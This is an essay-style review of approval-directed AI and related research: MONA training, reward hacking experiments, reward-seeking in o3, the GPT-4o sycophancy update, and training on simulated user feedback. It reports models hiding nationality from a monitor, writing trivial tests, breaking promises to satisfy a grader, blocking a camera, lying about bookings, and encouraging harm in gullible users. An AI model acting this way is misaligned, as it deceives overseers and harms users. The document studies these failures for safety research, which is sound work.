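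Approval can leave open choices that mainly affect beings other than the human, so the claim that the differences are largely effects on the human is too strong. Zhu's story ends with the AI running quintillions of simulations of tortured beings to find out how best to keep the uploads blissful. The uploads never rated those simulations, and the main effects are on the simulated beings.

In *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*, Zhu later discussed unrecognised moral decisions with Christiano. Christiano's example was "mindcrime", meaning harm to minds that exist inside a computation. He accepted that an AI could destroy a great deal of value by getting such a decision wrong without realising it needed to learn more, but he denied that this would make the AI incorrigible.

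Still, approval is worse at correcting an AI's effects on the human than its other effects. If Arthur builds Hugh an ugly bridge, Hugh will notice and rate the next design accordingly. But if Arthur changes Hugh's idea of what makes a bridge beautiful, Hugh will judge the next design by his new standard and may see nothing to correct.

In his 2017 essay, Christiano expects a corrigible AI to correct drift in its own values. This self-correction does not help here, because it takes the overseer's values as the standard.

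### Rating the forecast instead of the step

In the outlook model, Hugh could have prevented the move to 10 if he had known where it led. Christiano's Hugh is supposed to consider each action at length, so he ought to think about where it leads. How much that helps depends on what the forecast includes.

Suppose that Hugh at position $x$ rates finishing at position $y$ as

$$R(x,y) = 0.91 - 0.01(y-x-1)^2$$

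with any result below 0 counted as 0. This Hugh would like to be one step further along than he is, and doesn't want to end up far away. As before, he gives 0.90 to staying put, 0.91 to moving up by one, and 0.10 to moving up by ten. The formula lowers the rating for moving down by one to 0.87, which does not change what Arthur does.

First, suppose Arthur shows Hugh a plan for all ten steps. From 0, Hugh's favourite plan moves him to 1 and leaves him there. Arthur makes the move immediately and asks again. From 1, Hugh's favourite plan now ends at 2. If they repeat this at every step, Hugh reaches 10. He sincerely favoured each plan, but each was wrong as a forecast because it didn't account for him changing the plan after each move.

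Suppose the forecast also includes Hugh's later approvals. At the tenth and last step, he will approve +1 wherever he is. At the ninth, he knows this. Moving up now would mean finishing two positions above where he is, which he rates 0.90, while staying would mean finishing one position above, which he rates 0.91, so he stays. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so Hugh stays at 0 for nine steps, then moves once and finishes at 1.

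Hugh's preferences and the rule Arthur followed were the same in both versions. An accurate forecast alone changed the destination from 10 to 1. Present approval can therefore control where a series of actions leads, provided that Hugh considers how his later selves will respond when he rates an action.

This condition is hard to meet because Arthur has to predict Hugh's future judgements, and Hugh has to understand the prediction well enough to rate it. The calculation also requires a known last step, which a helper that works for Hugh indefinitely would not have. The AI in Zhu's story could not have given such a forecast, because it did not know where the uploads were heading. If Hugh must judge distant futures, Christiano's design also loses one of its main attractions.

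The timing of the forecast also matters. Once Hugh is at 10, he gives a return to 0 a rating of 0, so showing him how far he has moved would not make him want to go back.

Christiano suggested a less demanding safeguard in the later discussion with Zhu. An AI would need great sophistication to judge which binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that an agreement binding all its future behaviour is a big deal. Simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources would mostly be enough. Such an AI could have warned the uploads before they committed to eternal bliss, even if it hadn't foreseen that choice years earlier. But it would have had no obvious reason to give a warning in the outlook model, where each move is small and Hugh could reverse it at the time.

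Rohin Shah, replying to Armstrong, suggested that the AI should ideally tell the billionaire all the ways it foresees he could be convinced, then ask which he would endorse. The billionaire would then judge which path to take as well as each lesson. I expect this to help most when there are few options and he can understand how each would affect him.

### Whether human reflection is robust

Zhu said the conclusion would change if human reflection were robust, meaning roughly that people who keep examining and revising their views tend to reach a good place despite mistakes and detours. An AI that continuously optimised for present approval would then leave few important variables open and lead to very good outcomes by default.

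To see what this would change in the outlook model, suppose Hugh gives his highest rating to whichever move takes him towards position 3, and to staying put once he is there. From any starting point between −7 and 13, he reaches 3 within ten steps, and nobody has to forecast the destination. If Arthur occasionally proposes the wrong move, Hugh will take longer to arrive, but his later ratings will bring him back. Arthur's objective is the same as before, so whether approved paths end in different places depends partly on what people are like.

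Convergence would not be enough for Zhu's conclusion, since position 3 might be a prejudice that everyone eventually adopts. Zhu wanted people to have "metaphilosophical competence", roughly the ability to reason well about how to settle philosophical questions. Zhu proposed that having it might mean that following a series of suggestions, each of which you would enthusiastically endorse, is actually good for you. This gives no way to check in advance whether people have this competence.

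Like Dai, Zhu thought that philosophical ignorance might persist indefinitely and that people's values might not converge on reflection. Neither Zhu nor Christiano offered much evidence on either point in their exchange, and no one has observed how people's values change over centuries of reflection with superhuman help.

In a discussion with Christiano under Armstrong's post, Dai described one way that honest help could go wrong. An AI tells its user that, as it understands moral philosophy, the user should probably value something they currently don't, and it offers to explain the main arguments on both sides. The AI is honest throughout, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to understand also make them very convincing. The user could ask many questions and still end up convinced of something false.

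Christiano accepted that people who need to answer a moral question quickly may get it wrong, with or without an AI. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and did not expect it to remove the possibility of moral error. Dai replied that nobody had asked for an AI that removes that possibility. Dai wanted an AI at least as competent at moral philosophy as at science, technology and persuasion. That seems a fair request, because the danger in the example comes from an AI that is better at persuading people than at judging what is worth believing.

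Christiano and Dai also discussed whether an AI should be corrigible to its original user or to the user as they are now. Christiano chose the current user, because only that choice gives a basin of attraction. Dai pointed out that the AI could then move the basin. Christiano agreed and said the AI should change the user's values only in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than with ordinary reflection.

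Dai worried that, under this answer, small errors could compound in the AI's understanding of how users want their values to change. Dai also worried that users might have little idea of how they want to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies would largely decide for them. In the outlook model, if Hugh has no view on how he should change, he rates all three moves equally, and Arthur's habit determines where Hugh goes.

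Christiano agreed that these were open problems that corrigibility does not solve by itself, though he gave them a much lower priority than alignment. He thereby conceded much of what Zhu needed to show. An AI could be corrigible to Hugh at every step and still leave open whether Hugh was changing for the better.

### The same drift without AI

Christiano mainly objected that Zhu's story had little to do with AI. A civilisation that never built AI, but gradually gained new technologies and became smarter, could reach the same end. The people in the story have had much more time to think than we have, and they have greater intelligence and more shared knowledge. Christiano asked why they would make worse decisions than people today. In any case, he did not count difficulties that would exist without AI as part of AI alignment.

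Zhu expected civilisation to go wrong by default even without AI, particularly if one group with a single ideology gained decisive control. If humanity avoided that, Zhu was much more optimistic. Zhu thought good ideas spread when enough powerful people listen to reasonable people, and everyone else roughly copies the powerful. AI could make one group so powerful that this process would fail if that group did not listen. This worry is plausible, but it is mostly about who controls the AI and would arise even if the AI did not seek approval.

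Dai suggested that the method used to align an AI might itself speed up some kinds of thinking more than others. If it sped up technology and persuasion more than moral philosophy, people would face larger choices without becoming much better at making them. Christiano agreed that uneven progress was an important problem, but thought it needed separate solutions.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Christiano thought it plausible that changes in work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion had affected people's values, in ways they did not endorse, more than AI will. Dai expected AI to mediate most contact between people, and so to have a greater effect than any earlier communications technology. Christiano granted that the effect would be larger than that of past changes, but noted that an aligned AI would be trying to limit the disruption. He saw no principled reason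 to expect past changes to be good and changes from AI to be bad. In both cases, people lose the chance to let their values develop in the way they would most endorse.

The comparison shows that this problem existed before approval-directed AI, but AI could make it worse. Schools, employers, churches and families have often pulled people in different directions, which gives people some chance to notice and resist any one influence. If millions of people consult copies of the same helper about most decisions, a slight lean in its advice could affect all of them in the same way at every step. In the outlook model, which exaggerates how easily people move, a consistent lean moves someone a distance of 1,000 over 1,000 steps, compared with about 26 for random pushes.

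## Training an AI on approval of its next step

Christiano defined Arthur as an agent that follows Hugh's ratings, but developers would need a training method to build such an agent. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with both its own score and the scores that come after it.

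Suppose Arthur is trained on Hugh's ratings, and Hugh rates every action before Arthur carries it out. If Arthur does something on Monday that makes Hugh easier to please, Hugh's ratings rise on Tuesday, and training makes Arthur more likely to repeat what it did on Monday. So, in addition to asking for approval in advance, the training must not credit Monday's action for Tuesday's ratings.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a method for training an AI on approval of its next step, which they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The training is myopic because it strengthens an action only according to that action's own score. Any foresight has to come from the overseer, who scores the action partly by how useful it looks for the future. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea, which they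 made precise enough to test.

### The two objectives

Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, and let $r(s_i, a)$ be the score for taking action $a$ there. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that always picks the action with the highest value of

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_T\right]$$

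The terms in brackets are the scores that the policy earns at every later step up to the last one, $T$, and $\gamma$ sets how much they count. MONA drops them and picks the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate score, such as whether a piece of code ran, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

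The overseer must make this estimate without checking what the action led to, but can still make it carefully. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah would allow the overseer to hear the agent's explanation or to spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. In the comments, Shah suggested that when an agent operates a computer, the overseer should probably also see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. This would prevent many silly mistakes without showing the overseer how the whole task turned out.

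An agent trained this way can do better than its overseer. Suppose Hugh accurately rates each chess move by his chance of winning if he took over afterwards. An agent that always plays the highest-rated move will win at least as often as Hugh, and more often if he sometimes overlooks moves that he would rate highly. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

They also prove, using a causal definition of incentive, that MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence later situations or scores, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to influence all of them. Under MONA, Arthur therefore has no reason to influence Hugh on Monday to improve Tuesday's ratings. By the same theorem, Arthur still has an incentive to influence Monday's rating, for example by making a proposal look better than it is.

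### Three experiments

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers would not want. MONA targets hacks that work only if the agent combines at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which ordinary reinforcement learning could easily find such a hack. They trained agents in each environment with and without MONA, and in the two that involved language models, they used the same scores for both.

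In one environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The score for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini already coded too well for training to improve it, so the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer.

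Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. For example, it might test only that a counting function returns 0 for an empty list, then write code that always returns 0. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score, but it wrote better tests, and its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

The reason MONA worked here is not obvious. Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, pointed out to David Lindner, one of the method's designers, that trivial tests can be perfectly correct, so they should score as well as thorough tests in the first step, even under MONA. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If the scores had been exactly equal, training would not have pushed the model being trained towards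 either kind of test, and Lindner would have relied on its existing habits. This is an example of the outlook model's near-tie in a real training run. MONA removed the pressure towards trivial tests, but something else had to favour thorough ones.

In another environment, the model had to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any mention or hint of nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best average score without nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

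The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, while the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored close to 1, even though the monitor almost never objected to the latter's summaries. The latter model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing nationalities in this way made this model's decisions much worse but had no effect on the model trained with MONA.

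The team later noticed that in one run they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model had hidden it anyway. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore produce this kind of concealment even when nobody penalises openness.

Lindner did not think MONA ruled out hidden signals altogether. A summary might differ slightly between Welsh and English applicants by accident, and MONA rewards the model for picking up on that difference in the second step. Lindner guessed that stronger training might have led the model to do so.

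The last environment was a four-by-four grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but the agent could score twice by first using a box to block the camera. They calculated the overseer's approval from how good each position was for an agent that behaved as intended, then sometimes added random errors.

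MONA produced the intended behaviour. When training also counted scores from further ahead, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When approval was less accurate, training had to count more steps ahead for the agent to perform well, but even with large errors, the agent did the task without hacking in at least one setting.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data the MONA team released, then replaces the calculated approval with a learned one. Heath trained one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval score.

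| Training | Agent hacked | Agent did as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The hack did not return with learned approval, but the agent usually failed at the task. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. Because the agent rarely pushed in one box as intended, its behavior is also weak evidence about whether it would cheat once it became competent.

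The overseers in these experiments were language models or formulas whose standards did not change during training, not people whom the agent could influence. The results support the claim that one-step credit removes the pressure to prepare for later scores. The experiments did not test whether it protects Hugh from gradual changes in his outlook, since each change might earn his approval at the time.

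### What it costs in capability

MONA nearly always gets a lower measured score than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not maximise the total score. In the loan task it scored about 0.6 points lower, out of a possible 1. An agent could earn those points only by using nationality, which the designers did not want. In the programming task, MONA scored lower on the model's own tests but produced better code.

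These results may understate how much useful performance MONA loses, because the researchers chose tasks in which the extra score came from cheating. In other tasks, an agent might earn extra score through a good strategy that nobody had foreseen, and MONA would lose that too. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first and later proved brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its value would not have approved it. Because of this potential loss, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

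Filan thought move 37 was a poor example, because Lee took it seriously immediately, and commentators found it unusual but did not dismiss it. Some later discoveries by Go programs fit the argument better, since people understood them only after playing on for about ten moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea. The experiment would directly measure how much performance is lost by training on approval, which the published experiments do not.

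Byrnes, who wrote sceptically about this kind of training before MONA appeared, doubts that it can make an AI both safe and highly capable. As in the nanotechnology example, the overseer's approval can't guide an agent through ideas that the overseer doesn't understand.

Lindner answers that people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had. Lindner regularly sees such research proposals from students, and expects an agent trained on these judgements to become a much better researcher than the person judging it. This is plausible for proposals an expert can assess by reading them, but less reassuring for research whose value becomes clear only after years of work. Byrnes's doubt is mainly about AI capable of that kind of research.

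### Letting the outcome back in

A developer might try to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what each action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which decided on the loan. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training still gave each action credit only for its own score, but the model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to it.

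The approval had come to depend on what happened after the action. In Hugh's case, if an overseer waits to see how satisfied Hugh is and then approves the action that satisfied him, the agent receives $H_1(a)$'s rating as if it were $H_0$'s. Training in single steps can't prevent this, because the score for a single step already reflects the influence on Hugh.

Accurate predictions can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how the loan decision will score. Some traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without saying how the model will get it, and the overseer would then approve the summary. They therefore want approval to depend on whether the overseer can see why an action helps. The safest version they describe rewards an action only if it would help the overseer complete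 the task personally. It is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan.

### Why approvals must not be added up

An agent trained to maximise the total of its overseer's approvals across all steps does best if the result the overseer hopes for never arrives. Each approval is already a forecast of how the rest of the task will go, so the total counts the same hoped-for result again at every step until it arrives.

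Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse an example with this structure. Suppose Arthur is looking for grants for Hugh and has a 1% chance of finding a suitable one at each step. Once Arthur has an application ready, Hugh loses 1 point for each step that Arthur keeps it open. If Arthur submits it, Hugh gains 100 points at the next step, and Arthur starts searching again. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gains Hugh 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

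Now suppose Hugh rates each situation by how promising it is. Relative to searching, he rates having an application ready at about 97 and receiving the money at about 99. Arthur gets the highest total rating by preparing one application and never submitting it. This gives about 97 per step, compared with an average of 1.9 for going through the full cycle. Hugh stays hopeful but loses a point at every step, the worst possible result in the example.

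If Arthur instead compares the actions available now, as MONA does, it submits the application, because submitting leads to a situation rated 99 and waiting leads to one rated 97. The same ratings work well for choosing between actions at one moment, but not as rewards to add up over time.

A small mistake of this kind can be enough to stop Arthur from ever submitting an application. Suppose Arthur's score matches Hugh's real gains and losses, except that it gives 5 points instead of −1 for having an application ready. Waiting then earns 5 points per step, compared with about 1.03 per step for the full cycle, so Arthur keeps waiting.

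Marklund and colleagues also show how developers could make the mistake by accident. A common way to learn what people want is to ask them to choose between short sequences of events, then assume they chose the one with more reward in it. But people also consider where each sequence would leave them. The researchers prove that when each choice is between two single steps, the learned score measures how promising a situation is and does not separate out what is good in itself. Their strongest results concern the three-situation example, but they expect similar failures wherever big rewards are rare and it is easy to linger just short of one.

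Some researchers once used "process supervision" for a method similar to MONA. According to Lindner, the term now usually means training that scores each step of a model's reasoning but still maximises the sum of the scores. If those scores reflect how promising a step looks, the training has the flaw in the grant example. Adding up Hugh's approvals would also restore the incentive to make him more generous on Monday so that he gives higher ratings for the rest of the week. When MONA's designers let an agent look several steps ahead, they add up the immediate scores but count the approval only once, at the end.

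### Separating the action from the question

Another problem can arise within a single step, because training systems often record feedback on an action after carrying it out, when it may already have affected the person giving the feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), several years before MONA.

The simplest solution is to describe each action to the overseer and record a rating before acting, but this takes up the overseer's time at every step. Uesato and colleagues instead have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training uses the answer only to adjust how often the agent chooses the action it asked about.

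Suppose Hugh would rate an admission of error 0.7 and flattery 0.3, but being flattered makes him add 0.5 to any rating he gives. If Arthur flatters him and then asks him to rate the flattery, he gives it 0.8, so ordinary training favours flattery over the admission. If the action Arthur takes and the action it asks about are drawn separately, Hugh is just as likely to have been flattered when he rates the admission as when he rates the flattery. Both average ratings rise by the same amount, and the admission stays 0.4 ahead.

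The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating equally. The accounts example breaks this assumption, because once the flattery has worked, Hugh rates flattery 0.95 but still rates the admission 0.7. If Arthur flatters Hugh with probability $p$, the average rating for flattery is

$$0.3(1-p) + 0.95p$$

This exceeds 0.7 once $p$ is above about 62%. If Arthur starts out mostly honest, training will make it more honest, but if it starts out flattering Hugh most of the time, training will make it flatter him more. So separating the action from the question helps most when the agent rarely manipulates at the start. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering fall outside their assumption. When the assumption held, their agents did their tasks well in a simulated three-dimensional world without tampering, while standard agents tampered.

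Also in 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by David Krueger and colleagues, described another way for the incentive to return. They gave agents a choice between a better score now and a better score at the next step. Each agent's training counted only the immediate score, so it should have learned to take the better score now. But when they added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the more successful agents and dropped the others, agents could learn to give up a better score now for better scores later. The outer loop compared scores over many steps, so it favoured agents whose earlier choices had improved their later situations.

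A company could build such a loop without noticing. Suppose it trains several helpers with MONA, tries each on customers for a month and keeps the one with the highest ratings at the end. A helper that made its customers easier to please would have an advantage, even though no training step rewarded it for that. Krueger and colleagues suggested moving learners between environments during training, so that an agent does not benefit from the changes it made to its environment. For personal helpers, that would mean judging each one on users it had no chance to influence.

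### Misleading the judge in advance

Richard Ngo argued against relying on this kind of training in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*. Filan put one of its arguments to Lindner. Overseers who judge an action by its likely consequences have to imagine the future, and they can get it wrong. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer expects the book to sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the first step of a harmful plan, just as ordinary reinforcement learning might have done.

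Lindner agreed that an agent could follow such a plan and still get the highest possible approval. But training improves an agent through small changes, and Lindner thought these were unlikely to produce the harmful plan, because the early steps of a hack usually look odd to a person and score a little worse than honest work. Lindner did not claim that this rules the plan out.

Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story in which small changes are enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer predicts that they would rate the chemical highly while under its influence, takes that as a good sign, and approves it now. Each slightly stronger version then earns more approval. Lindner could not rule this out and said it depended on how likely such cases were.

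The danger arises when the overseer foresees the good result but not how the AI will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to reward the plan, and one who understands the method will reject it. Lindner thought it would be rare for someone to predict the outcome so well while missing what was wrong with the method. Filan suggested a more ordinary case, in which the AI proposes setting up a company or a computer program with a certain goal. The overseer can be confident that the company or program will achieve the goal without knowing what it will do along the way. This seems a serious gap, because people often delegate work so that they don't have to follow the details.

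The blog post lists the problem Zhu raised as a limitation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the path to a disastrous hack might be the one that "seems best to humans at each step". MONA removes the reward for planning such a path, but it gives the overseer no way to recognise one.

MONA also does not prevent persuasion that works within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes used a one-step hack, writing code that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. They argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to spot than multi-step ones, since a single step gives an agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less chance to reach situations that nobody understands. Lindner would make each step as long as possible without allowing the AI to do catastrophic or irreversible harm within it.

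One reader worried that an agent trained this way would learn to produce steps that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that this was unlikely for a weak system doing a simple task. If the overseer wrongly approves of clicking a restaurant's menu, the next good step is to go back and click "Book", and the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. Another reply was that it is easier to deceive someone about the result of weeks of work than about one step of it.

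These replies are more convincing when the AI's next step is a click than when it is a message. A single message can flatter Hugh, frighten him or leave out what he most needs to know, and a mistake he makes because of it may not be obvious at the next step. Lindner noted that companies already train chatbots on people's ratings in roughly this way, usually optimising one response at a time. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot fix chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One-step training therefore still leaves the helper with a reason to please its judge, at least until the judge gives a rating.

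### Does an agent trained on approval come to want approval?

Training rewards an agent for what it does, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour. Arthur might learn to do what Hugh would approve of once he understood the proposal, to get the best rating for the current step, or to get good ratings from Hugh in general. If it aimed for good ratings in general, it would have a reason to change Hugh, even though MONA had never rewarded it for doing so.

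*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar question in models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's work is scored by an automated process called a grader. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' wishes can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

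To test whether the model would side with the grader or with its users or developers, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one coding style and the users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy used the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader. The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a model that read them in its instructions might suspect a test.

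They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and developers, changed little.

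The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. There were two copies of each version of the model. One had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
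|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one example, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests that would fail if the model kept its word, then made the promise and broke it. The same gap also widened in a separate task where the model could falsify a report.

Training that rewards cheating seems to make a model's choices depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained on coding problems until it learned to alter the tests. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted one style choice by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. For a similar pair of models based on Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 points to 15.

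The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways, but they alone can't easily explain the change between early and late versions of o3, because both versions received the same documents.

The study shows that a model can learn to aim at what its grader rewards, and that ordinary good behaviour may not reveal this. But these models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the study does not show what MONA would produce. Researchers could run a similar test on approval-trained helpers by teaching two copies of Arthur opposite beliefs about which kinds of advice will make Hugh more generous in his later ratings, while keeping their beliefs about his present standards the same. If the copies then gave Hugh different advice, Arthur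 would be aiming at Hugh's later approval, even though its training had rewarded only his present approval.

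## Judging afterwards: user ratings, hindsight and regret

One weakness of present approval is that Hugh has to judge an action before he knows how it turns out. He would rate blunt criticism of his funding application 0.4 beforehand and 0.9 after winning the money, and the later rating is the better guide. If ratings given afterwards were generally better, developers could ask people how things went instead of worrying about the overseer's foresight.

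Companies already collect one kind of rating after the fact, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's reply. These ratings combine the drawbacks of judging early and judging late. The user has read the reply, so it has already had some effect on them, and they may rate it within seconds, before they have thought much about it or seen what comes of it. In both earlier examples, a thumbs-up would favour the wrong action. Hugh would give one to praise for his draft because the funder hasn't turned it down yet, and to the flattery about his accounts because the flattery has already worked.

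### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, the company could see something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

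OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

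Before releasing the update, OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. User reactions were much the same kind of judgement that OpenAI had just added to the training, so they were unlikely to expose a fault in that judgement.

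OpenAI, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help a user who discovers a month later that the advice was bad, but not Alice, whose assistant was already maximising her long-term satisfaction when it soothed her into eating badly.

### Training on simulated users

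Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of user ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave it something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked.

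They tried this in four settings where they expected trouble:

| Setting | What the user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool failed to buy | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful | Leave out the risks so that the user would try it |
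| Politics | A question that revealed the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Problematic behaviour also increased markedly in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The ratings misled the training for different reasons in different settings. The user with the failed booking lacked a fact that would presumably have led them to give a thumbs-down. In the advice setting, the user could act on the advice partway through the conversation. The researchers made the simulated user enjoy the harmful action, which they admit is unrealistic, so the model raised the ratings of its later replies by changing what the user did and therefore how the user felt when rating them.

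None of this required much planning. Each therapy and politics conversation contained only one reply from the model, so there were no later ratings to plan for. Training in single steps, as in MONA, would not have removed the incentive, because the user gave the rating after reading the reply.

Williams and colleagues doubted that most real people in distress would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so they divided the therapy users into two groups, only one of which gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members from their background descriptions and encouraged harm only with them. In the main version, those descriptions hinted that the user was gullible or overdependent, but the model also learned to target the group when the descriptions contained no such hint. A developer who looked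 only at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong, and the model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The attempted fixes had mixed results. In one, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. In another, a separate model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and started steering users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler tactic. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations,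 but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

All of these users were simulated, and real users might be harder to exploit. Williams and colleagues respond that their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. That seems a modest assumption for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Showing raters the consequences

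If users give inaccurate ratings because they don't yet know the results, one remedy is to show them the results first. But real results can take a long time to arrive, and it would be unethical to let people come to harm for the sake of a more accurate rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the results instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

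In their main test, set in a shop, a chatbot can see the full details of three products, and a buyer has to ask it about them. The buyer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. In the ordinary version, the buyer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. In the hindsight version, the buyer first decides what to buy, another language model simulates what happens next, and the buyer then rates the chatbot knowing whether the television had 8K resolution. During training, a large language model played the buyer. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

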